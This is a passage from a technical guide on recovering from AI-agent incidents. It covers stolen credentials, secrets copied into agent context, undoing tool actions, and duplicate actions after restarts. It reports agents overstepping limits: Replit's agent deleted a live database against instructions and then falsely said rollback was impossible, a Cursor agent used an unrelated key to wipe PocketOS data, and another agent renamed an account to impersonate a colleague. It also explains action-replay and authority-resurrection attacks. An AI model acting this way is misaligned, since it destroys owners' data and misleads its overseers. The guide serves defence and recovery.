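| 10 minutes, then 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 1 hour |

If the payment company allows 20 refunds an hour and the average refund is £50, the thief could take £244,000 with the permanent key and £1,000 with a one-hour token. But the second row shows that an operator that reacts within minutes may be worse off with a self-contained token than with a permanent key, though few operators are that fast.

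The benefit of short-lived tokens disappears if the thief can obtain new ones, for example with a stolen refresh token. Even if the thief can't, an hour is enough time to copy a database.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. In 2025 it belonged to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records.

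The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, according to company notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud account and took customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either account.

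Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), says the attackers used the tokens to export Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. They searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected (The Hacker News, 2025).

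Salesloft first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, apparently about a week after the first revocation, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Sophos (2025), a security company that used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, sensibly rotated all its Drift-related secrets anyway.

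Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some integrations still switched off. It had rotated the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. But customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves, in the service that had issued it.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed timeline of its losses. The attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Salesforce and Salesloft first notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after they had revoked the tokens.

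Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into their support messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and rotated all of them between 26 and 29 August. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens, but the attackers had held them for 9 to 12 days. The Drift connection that exposed them had stopped working three days after the theft. An operator that revokes only the first stolen credential can leave the attacker with all the others that credential exposed.

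### An AI tool as the way in

The website-hosting company Vercel disclosed a similar incident on 19 April 2026. It began at Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. According to the security company Trend Micro, malware infected Context.ai around February, and attackers exploited its OAuth tokens for Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attackers took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and decrypted *environment variables*, the settings that a program reads when it starts.

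The attackers reached only environment variables that nobody had marked "sensitive", but programmers often keep keys in environment variables whether or not they mark them that way. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported that Vercel asked customers to rotate the exposed secrets. If the retailer had stored its payment key in an unmarked variable on Vercel, it would still have needed to revoke the key. The retailer also needs a list of every outside tool that holds a token to its systems, including tools that individual employees have connected.

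### The order of work

CoSAI has a playbook for stolen cloud credentials, written for attacks in which an intruder tricks a server into handing over the credentials its cloud company gave it. Staff isolate the server and disable the keys, then alert the security team. They cut back excessive permissions, check the storage logs to see what the intruder took, notify regulators and customers, and record the lessons. The playbook has no steps for issuing a replacement, removing access that the intruder created or finding other copies of the secret. With those added, the retailer's procedure looks like this:

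1. *Identify what the key can reach.* Staff look up its permissions and which programs use it. If this isn't already on file and someone is misusing the key, they revoke first and investigate afterwards, as CoSAI's playbook does.
2. *Revoke it.* They cancel the key, any refresh tokens and any sessions that the thief has open, then test that the old key fails.
3. *Issue a narrower replacement.* The new key can make refunds up to a set amount, only from the retailer's own servers, and no other program shares it.
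4. *Review its use.* They check every request made with the old key from the earliest possible leak until the test in step 2.
5. *Remove what the thief created.* This includes new keys, accounts, permissions and automated jobs, such as the guest user and workflows in Salesloft's GitHub account.
6. *Find and purge the copies.*

People's memory of what a key can do is unreliable. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. One belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters used in drones and toys. The developer said the key could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access. Keys of the same type can also give very different amounts of access. The 119 GitHub tokens in the study opened 9,720 code repositories, and one token accounted for up to 3,496 of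 them.

For the fourth step, the retailer needs the payment company's log as well as its own, because the thief's requests never passed through the agent. It can start with requests from unfamiliar network addresses. Salesloft told companies whose software connected to Drift to suspect any successful connection that used a Drift token from outside Drift's published addresses. If those companies had blocked such connections beforehand, many of the stolen tokens would probably have been useless.

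### Revoking at once or after a short delay

Many owners of leaked secrets don't revoke them. The credentials that Demir and colleagues found had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers e-mailed the owners, and within two weeks half of the exposures had been removed from the websites. But of the 1,175 credentials that had worked at the start, 865 still worked at that point, and 660 (56 per cent) still worked after nearly six months. Many owners evidently took the key off the page and assumed that was enough.

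GitGuardian's own measurements are similar, though the company has a commercial interest in alarming figures. GitGuardian (2026) reports that, of the secrets it found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as valid, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 per cent in January 2026. The company also sponsored Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), whose title gives a reason to automate revocation.

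According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), one reason teams leave secrets alone is that rotating them might cause an outage. Suppose the retailer's website uses the same payment key to charge customers. Revoking it immediately would stop sales worth £3,000 an hour, and finding and updating every program afterwards might take three hours, so the retailer could lose up to £9,000 in sales. If staff first spend half an hour listing the programs and preparing a new key, the thief could take another £500 in refunds, but the website might be down for only a few minutes.

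A short delay is defensible in that case because the extra loss is small and has a known limit. Staff should set a deadline for revoking the key and restrict what it can do in the meantime, for example by asking the payment company to block refunds made with it. Delay can also be reasonable when an intruder holds several keys and would notice the loss of one. It may then be better to prepare for an hour and revoke them all together.

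If the key can read customers' records or delete data, the retailer should revoke it at once and accept the outage, because attackers can move quickly. Those in the Cloudflare case needed three minutes. The retailer should also immediately revoke any key that has appeared in public, since it can't know how many people have it. Giving the website and the agent separate keys could avoid this choice between an outage and continued exposure. Keys with limited permissions also restrict what an agent can do by mistake, which matters in the PocketOS deletion described in the next section.

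### Where an LLM system copies secrets

Agents spread secrets in ways that ordinary programs don't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 *skills* (packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent) and found leaks in 520. Among the careless faults, 73.5 per cent involved programs that print or log secrets, as the retailer's programmer did. On an ordinary computer, that output might appear only on the programmer's screen, but agent software captures it and adds it to the model's context, where anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to ask for it.

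| Place | How a secret gets there | How to purge it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and conversations | A tool prints a key, or a customer pastes in a password | End the session, redact the stored transcript, and ask the provider to delete its copy |
| Traces and logs | The application records prompts, replies and tool arguments | Redact the value but keep the entry; do the same in any outside monitoring service |
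| Persistent memory | The agent saves a password for next time | Delete the note and any summaries made from it |
| Retrieval store | A support ticket or manual contains a key | Remove it from the source file, then rebuild that file's chunks |
| Tool configurations | Someone writes the key into a connection file | Replace it with a reference to a secrets manager |
| Code | A programmer or coding agent writes the key into a program | Remove it from the current version and the version history |
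| Command history and temporary files | The agent passes the key to a command or saves it to disk | Clear them on every machine the agent used |

A *secrets manager* is a service that stores keys and gives them to authorised programs on request. The refund code can then fetch the payment key when needed without passing it to the model. Many teams still write keys into files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in publicly exposed configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools. It also found that 28 per cent of leaks occurred only outside code repositories, for example in workplace chat, so searching the code alone would miss them.

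An agent can keep making new copies of a leaked credential while staff remove old ones. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions and exposed live passwords. The retailer should therefore stop its agent from reading such files before staff start removing copies.

Some copies will be out of reach. After Chen and colleagues reported the leaks, developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 *forks*, independent copies that other people had made. The main reason to revoke credentials before purging them is that a copy nobody finds can then do little harm.

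Purging is still worthwhile. An agent that finds a revoked key in its memory may keep trying to use it, and a log that recorded one key will also record the next one. The search may also turn up other secrets that are still valid, as Cloudflare's did.

The retailer needs a plain text search for this, since a random string of characters has no meaning for an embedding to represent. The search should also cover encoded forms, because a third of the exposures Demir and colleagues found were in encodings that anyone can reverse. To avoid handling whole secrets, they searched old web pages for the first 15 characters of each secret. The retailer should do the same, because pasting the full key into a search tool, or asking an LLM to look for it, would create another copy.

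### Backups that bring a secret back

Suppose a faulty update in October forces the retailer to restore its configuration from 10 September. That copy contains the revoked payment key, so the refund tool stops working. The failure is safe but confusing, and someone under pressure might fix it by asking the payment company to reactivate the key, which would give the thief access again.

Restoring the part of a system that decides who has access is more dangerous. If the retailer issues its own tokens for its order system and keeps the list of cancelled ones in the same database, restoring an older copy of that database makes tokens cancelled since that copy was made valid again. It can also bring back an account the thief created and staff later deleted. Restoring a checkpoint of a running agent can similarly revive a one-time token the agent has already used.

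Configuration files should refer to each secret by name and leave its value in the secrets manager, so that a restored file uses the current key. The retailer should also keep a dated list of revoked credentials and deleted accounts somewhere that a restore won't overwrite. After any restore, staff repeat the revocations and deletions listed since the restore point and confirm that the old keys still fail before they let traffic back in.

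## Reversing harmful tool actions

Revoking a key prevents further misuse but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. The same is true when an agent uses a valid key to do something nobody wanted. In the best-known cases, an agent deleted a live database, and the outcome depended on where the backups were stored.

### Deleted databases and what brought them back

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. An agent's answer about whether its action can be reversed is generated text and may be wrong, so staff should check the backup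 system themselves.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. The agent looked for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request that deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

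Crane created the key to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, calls it an account-wide token and says narrower kinds were available. Both descriptions can be true, because a key made for a small job can still have access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup made it easy to create a token with more access than the work needed. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, but one limited to the live project might not have, because these limits control which projects a token can reach, and a project can contain both domains and volumes.

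Accounts of what PocketOS lost differ mainly because Crane wrote his on the Saturday, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy and Railway still could not say, after 30 hours, whether it could recover anything newer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's later message that Railway had recovered the data. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, the customer has all its data back.

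Cooper said the restore took 30 minutes once he and Crane made contact. The recovery came about two days after the deletion, so most of the delay was apparently spent reaching someone who could do it.

Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. But the company keeps separate "disaster backups" off site for events such as hardware failure, which the agent's request did not destroy. A customer could not have planned on the recovery these backups made possible. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted a volume with the same command and asked in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

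A copy of the disk also doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a science-education business asked for the same help as PocketOS after someone deleted a schema, a group of tables, from inside its database. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, because Railway's safeguards were meant for the deletion of a whole volume. A command inside the database looks like ordinary use to the hosting company.

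### Backups the agent cannot delete

Replit's and PocketOS's users recovered their data because the agent's command had not deleted every copy. Backing up data often does not protect it from an agent that can delete the backups.

To find out whether its own backups qualify, the retailer should list every key the agent could find, including keys in files unrelated to the agent's work, and check what each one can delete. The backups belong in a separate account with its own login. The backup program needs a key that can add copies but cannot alter or remove them, and the storage service should block deletion of any copy for a fixed period, such as 30 days. The retailer needs both dated exports of the database's contents and copies of the disk, and it should practise restoring from each.

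Delaying deletion helps too. Before the incident, Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its website, but erased them immediately if the request came through its API. It now applies the delay to both. The delay is useful only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes the retailer's order database on the Friday evening before a bank holiday, the 48 hours will run out on Sunday, before the office reopens on Tuesday. The key used to request a deletion must also not be able to shorten the delay.

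Crane recommends requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to someone's phone. PocketOS had relied partly on written rules that told the agent not to run destructive commands, and when Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Such rules influence what a model requests, but only the service that receives the request can reliably block it.

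### Undoing a task step by step

Backups can restore a deleted database but do little for a task that touches several companies' systems. The usual method for such a task is the *saga*, Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 scheme of pairing each step of a long task with a compensating step.

In the notation of Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, the steps are T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and their compensations are C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

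Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The failed step needs no compensation, because each step is supposed to happen completely or not at all.

Suppose the retailer has two customers called Anna Smith. One writes that a £60 parcel never arrived, and gives her new address. The agent opens the other Anna Smith's account and does the following:

- T₁: changes the delivery address on the account
- T₂: refunds £60
- T₃: e-mails the account holder to confirm the refund and the new address
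- T₄: files a claim with the courier, which rejects it because that account has no missing parcel

The rejection sets off the compensations in reverse order.

| Compensation | What it can achieve | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| C₃: send a correction | The second Anna Smith learns that the e-mail was a mistake | She has already seen a stranger's address |
| C₂: take back the £60 | Staff may be able to cancel the refund if they act quickly | Later, she has to agree to return the money |
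| C₁: put back the old address | Future parcels go to the right place | A parcel may already have left for the wrong one |

Undoing steps in reverse order makes sense because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a program creates an order and then reserves stock for it, it should release the stock before deleting the order. Reverse order is less suitable for messages. The correction, C₃, would go out before anyone knew whether C₂ had worked, so it couldn't tell the customer what was happening with the £60. The retailer should warn people about the disclosed address immediately and send the final correction last.

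The agent would have had less to undo if it had taken its actions in a better order. If it had contacted the courier first, the claim would have failed before any money moved. The e-mail can't be taken back, so it should be sent last. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, automates part of this by delaying effects, where possible, until they are safe to release, and by compensating for effects already released if the task is abandoned.

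Sagas are also limited because their compensations run only when a step fails, which matters more with agents than with ordinary programs. If the second Anna Smith had also had a missing parcel, the courier would have accepted the claim, all four steps would have succeeded, and nothing would have triggered a reversal. The retailer therefore needs to check whether the result is right, in addition to relying on error messages from its tools.

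### Recording how to go back

SagaLLM adds separate validators to the saga. Each is given only a small amount of text and tests the agents' work against the task's constraints. A serious violation triggers compensation, just as a failed call would. The system records each operation's inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensating action, and the dependencies between operations. In its travel example, a trip involves five bookings within a $5,000 budget. If one booking fails, the system cancels those already made, subject to the suppliers' fees, and replans the affected part of the trip.

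Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding. In one, a traffic alert arrives at 1 p.m., after a driver has already reached the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which he set off for the airport at 1:05. Claude 3.7 acknowledged the alert but didn't allow more time for his journey. SagaLLM avoids such errors by keeping completed actions in a log that replanning can't change. This is good evidence that an agent needs an outside record of what it has done. But Chang and Geng give no success rates, and their system cancelled only entries in a schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how well compensation works on real hotel or bank transactions.

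Planarian deals with real changes to a database. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, place a program called a proxy between the agent and the outside service. When the agent sends a command in SQL, the usual database language, the proxy turns it into three steps that take effect together:

1. Copy the rows that the command will change or delete.
2. Run the command.
3. Record the identifiers of the affected rows.

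To reverse the command, the proxy writes the copied values back and deletes any rows the command added. It reverses several commands by working backwards through its log. If it can't find a compensation for a command, it doesn't run the command. Planarian also restores the agent's own files and running programs, so that a report the agent has written doesn't describe database changes that have been undone.

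The main test of database recovery used 50 tasks, with commands recorded from an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. Saving the state after every request and then rolling back added 3 per cent to the time the tasks took, a delay nearly any operator could accept. However, Guo and colleagues did not report how often the restored database was correct. The prototype's compensations cover only SQL, and its guarantee holds only if nobody else changes the data the agent is working on.

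That assumption fails when staff edit the same records as the agent. Suppose the retailer's agent changes the delivery instructions on 40 orders when it should have changed four. Before anyone notices, warehouse staff correct five of the wrong ones by hand. Restoring all 40 saved rows would erase those corrections. The reversal should change a row only if it still contains what the agent wrote.

### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

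Sometimes the harmful action is an attempt to fix something, as it was at PocketOS. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, such as a wrong setting that stops one program from reaching another. The system has a rule, called *transactional no-regression*, that a repair must not leave the service worse than before.

To apply the rule, the system needs a number for how bad things are. The severity μ of a state *s* is

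μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive weights. A complete crash has infinite severity.

Before each repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not increased, the repair stands. If it has, an undo agent reverses the commands using an *undo stack*, a list of the state each resource was in before each change. The agent starts with the newest entry and works back to the oldest. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, when asked to delete a file, it moves the file to a backup volume instead.

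If the fault starts with severity *b*, the guarantee is that its severity is at most *b* whenever a repair has ended. This holds because reading logs doesn't change the severity, a repair that the system keeps has not raised it, and undoing a repair returns it to its earlier value. The argument requires every undo to be exact and only one agent to make changes at a time.

It also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call this path hidden because the other agents don't see it, but customers using the service would.

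The tests used simulated cloud services and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On the 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine, and the next best agent solved six. The comparison that matters most for rollback is between versions of STRATUS itself:

| Version | Problems solved, of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one first | 9 |

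A second attempt rarely worked if the first had already damaged the system. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and a newer model might get more repairs right the first time, but the difference is large. STRATUS also cost about four times as much to run as the benchmark's own agent and took nearly four times as long.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50 per cent), while the benchmark's own agent solved 9 per cent. This result deserves less weight because in eight of the problems, STRATUS relied on the artificial faults disappearing when it restarted the affected programs. Chen and colleagues admit that this may not work on real faults. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, so a repair that lost data could still pass. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that companies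 already use other agents of this kind on live systems, but that every report of the results comes from the company that built the agent.

The retailer could use the rule only with a measure of severity that included errors such as wrongly paid refunds. These trigger no alert and break no machine, so STRATUS's formula would give them a severity of zero. A count of refunds without a matching return would detect them.

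### Looking for a way back before acting

*POLAR* looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it doesn't find a good enough one. A person first lists, for each tool, which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR uses this list and the current records to try to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo it.

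Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the list writer's confidence in the entry. A compensation that recovers only part of what the action changed scores *w* × (1 − loss), and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose the retailer gives "charge a card" a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, because a refund doesn't recover the processing fee. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so POLAR allows the charge. If the same request also includes an e-mail to the customer, the e-mail scores 0 and POLAR blocks both actions.

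The tests simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six mostly small models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. It did best with the airline, where four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, it lowered the score for five of the six models. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and during its runs POLAR blocked 150 requests to return delivered goods. Returns are hard to reverse, but they make up a large part of what customers ask a shop's agent to do.

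Even the airline result may have little to do with the search for an inverse. In a further test with one model, POLAR could use only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so POLAR refused almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing nearly every change seems to have helped a weak agent about as much as refusing selectively. POLAR also never carried out any of the inverses it found, so it is unknown whether they would have worked.

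For the retailer, the search is more useful for deciding which requests go to staff. POLAR has a setting that prompts for confirmation when it finds no inverse, but there are no reliable results for that setting yet.

| System | How it prepares to undo | If an action has no undo | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Pairs each step with a compensation | Assumes that every step has one | Whether plans respected their constraints |
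| Planarian | Copies the affected rows just before the change | Refuses it | Extra running time |
| STRATUS | Keeps a stack of earlier states | Refuses it or substitutes a reversible one | Repairs completed |
| POLAR | Searches a hand-written list of inverses | Refuses it | Tasks completed |

None of these tests measured how often a compensation put right a harmful action in a live system.

### When the compensation fails

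STRATUS and Planarian refuse any action they can't reverse, so every action they allow has a compensating action to undo it. This rule is reasonable for server settings and database rows, but it would prevent a support agent from sending e-mail.

The compensation also has to succeed, often weeks later and through another company's system. A hotel may refuse a cancellation, or a customer may have closed the card. If the retailer revokes the agent's payment key at the start of an incident, any automatic reversal that uses that key will fail, so staff need a separate key for repairs that the agent never holds.

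If a compensating action times out, the agent may not know whether it took effect. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests agents' recovery separately from their skill at the task, found severe duplication when the reply confirming an action was lost. A retailer that owes a customer £60 could pay it twice this way.

Finally, the compensation can succeed but destroy someone else's work, as with the 40 delivery instructions. STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, but that lock doesn't stop a human engineer from editing the same settings.

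Restoring an agent's own state does not reverse its harmful tool actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of these runs involved answering questions, so the figures are weak evidence about payments or deletions.

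Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information through a company's chat system. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restarting the agent from an earlier checkpoint would not restore the account's original name. To do that, staff would need a record of the change that survives the restart.

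### Putting things right for other people

An action that has affected someone outside the organisation may be impossible to reverse. Recovery then means telling the person, correcting any false information still in use, and paying for the loss.

Crane spent the Saturday after the deletion helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some new customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. Railway recovered the data too late for people who had turned up that morning to collect cars and found that the rental firm had no record of them.

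In the Anna Smith case, the retailer should first phone the customer whose address it disclosed. She may have a reason to keep it private, and she can protect herself only if she knows about the disclosure. The retailer should then ask the other Anna Smith to delete the e-mail, without revealing anything more about the first. British data-protection law also requires the retailer to report such a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

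A correction has to reach every organisation that received the false information. Changing the address in the retailer's database doesn't change the label on a parcel that has already left, so someone has to call the courier. How soon the correction arrives also matters. In the blender incident, the agent gave 45 customers the false returns policy and paid 12 of them. The other 33 need to hear the real policy before they throw the goods away expecting a refund.

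The 12 customers who received money did nothing wrong, because the retailer's agent told them to keep the goods. The retailer could send a prepaid label and ask for an expensive item back, but collecting a cheap one may cost more than it is worth. If a customer has already thrown the item away because of what the agent said, the fair thing is to let the refund stand. The law may also require this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong description of bereavement fares.

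Payment should cover what the mistake cost the person, which can exceed the sum the agent moved. If the agent charges a customer £180 twice and this pushes her account into an unarranged overdraft with £25 in fees, refunding £180 leaves her £25 short. The retailer should ask whether she had other costs, since its records won't show them.

A person should approve each of these messages and payments, because the agent may still be using the records that caused the mistake and could send the apology to the wrong Anna Smith. Staff also need one list of who is affected, what each person has been told and what the retailer has paid, so that two employees don't send the same customer different explanations or pay the same claim twice.

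## Restarting an agent without repeating its actions

Recovery can itself cause a harmful action. Suppose the retailer's agent crashes halfway through a conversation and the software restarts it from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its context and working environment. If the agent paid a refund after that checkpoint, the customer has the money and the payment company has a record of it, but the restored agent has no record and may pay the refund again.

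### What a checkpoint saves

The 12 systems that Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *Safe to Resume?* differ in how much they save. Some save only the conversation and the steps still to do, others save project files, and the most thorough save a whole virtual machine, including its running programs. None can restore a payment company's records or a customer's inbox.

The restored parts may also come from different moments. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent removes malware from a project, scans the clean files and records that they passed. If a recovery then restores the infected files but keeps the scan record, the agent may release the malware as verified. This mistake is easy to make in at least one product they studied, which lets users restore the files and the task history separately.

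Agent frameworks also differ in whether they repeat finished steps after a restart. Khan (2026) tested five in *Resume Means Resume*. CrewAI repeated completed work when a run was restored, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph repeated some work after a crash, but not after a pause for human approval. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, usually all of them carried out the approved action, so one approved refund could be issued twice. An operator can test whether a restart repeats actions by killing the agent just after a dummy refund, restarting it and counting the refunds.

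### A refund paid twice

A request is *idempotent* if sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. "Refund £60" is not idempotent, so programmers attach an *idempotency key*, a unique label for the request. If Stripe receives the same key again with the same details, it returns the original result without issuing another refund. If the details have changed, it rejects the request.

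This works well for an ordinary program, which saves its request and sends an identical copy. An LLM agent may write the request afresh:

1. A customer reports a broken lamp, and staff approve a £60 refund. The software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up the key "refund-7f3a" and requests the refund.
3. The payment company records the key and pays £60.
4. The agent crashes while writing the confirmation e-mail.
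5. The software restores the checkpoint. The agent's context now contains the approval, but neither the key nor the payment.
6. The agent makes up the key "refund-c912" and requests the refund.
7. The payment company has never seen this key, so it pays another £60.

The customer now has £120, and each payment looks legitimate in the payment company's records. Calculating the key from the text of the request might not help, because the keys will differ if the agent gives the reason as "broken lamp" the first time and "lamp arrived broken" the second.

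Agents that haven't been restored handle keys much better. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services that sometimes failed to answer. Where every service accepted keys, agents resent a slow request with its original key 432 times, and none of these caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 per cent of those led to duplicates. Agents invented a new key in only two cases, and both led to duplicates. But these agents could still see the original key in their context, whereas an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can't.

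The key therefore has to come from outside the model. The retailer's refund code can build it from the return number, such as "return-5512-refund", and ignore any key the agent proposes. A return keeps the same key however many times the agent restarts, and a second broken lamp gets its own return number and refund.

### Repeated actions and revived approvals

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the double refund *action replay* and shows that someone could cause it deliberately. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent pays, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. Each time Bob does this, the software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays him again under a new reference number.

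They also describe *authority resurrection*, in which a restore brings back a credential that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use code for a £400 refund, and the agent uses it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to refund a friend instead. The agent has the code again and doesn't remember using it. If the refund system checks only that the code is genuine, the friend gets £400. The approval log shows one properly authorised refund, so an auditor would have to compare it with the payments to notice the fraud.

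Zheng and colleagues tested both problems on Claude Code, running Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank and approval service. The agent paid twice in all ten restored runs and in none of the ten runs without a restore. Reusing a spent approval code worked both times when the service checked only the code's signature, but a service that kept a list of spent codes rejected every attempt. Each checkpoint was just before the irreversible action, so the tests show that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

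ACRFence is their proposed defence. A program between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible action, with its arguments and the branch of the run it belonged to. The log is not part of the checkpoint, so restoring the agent doesn't erase it. After a restore, a small LLM compares each new request with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times:

- If the request means the same as a logged one, the program returns the recorded answer without running the action again.
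- If it differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, the program blocks it and shows the earlier record. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch.
- If it reuses a spent credential, the program tells the agent before the attempt.

In the lamp example, the second request would match the first on customer and amount. The agent would receive the answer "£60 refunded" and go on to write its e-mail.

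Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the model that does the comparing would be wrong. The retailer would pay twice if the model missed a match, and a customer with two broken lamps would get only one refund if it reported a false match. For refunds, ordinary code that compares return numbers would be safer than a model's judgement.

The log needs an entry both before and after each action. If the program writes to the log only once the payment company has answered, a crash between sending the payment and logging it leaves no record of the payment. With an entry marked "started" but never "finished", the restarted agent can at least see that a payment may have gone through.

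### When nobody knows whether the payment happened

A lost response creates the same doubt even without a crash. In their November 2026 study of long-horizon agents, Wang and colleagues point out that a missing response doesn't prove the request failed, because the service may have acted before the connection dropped. None of their runs changed an outside system, so the evidence on this point comes from other experiments.

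The agent can send the request again regardless, which is *blind retry*, or it can first ask the outside system what happened, which is *reconciliation*. Suppose the refund request times out:

| What really happened | Blind retry | Check first, resend if nothing is there | Resend with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | Pays once | Pays once | Pays once |
| The refund went through and the response got lost | Pays twice | Pays once, if the records are up to date | Pays once |
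| The request is still in progress | Pays twice | Pays twice, if the check comes too early | Pays once |

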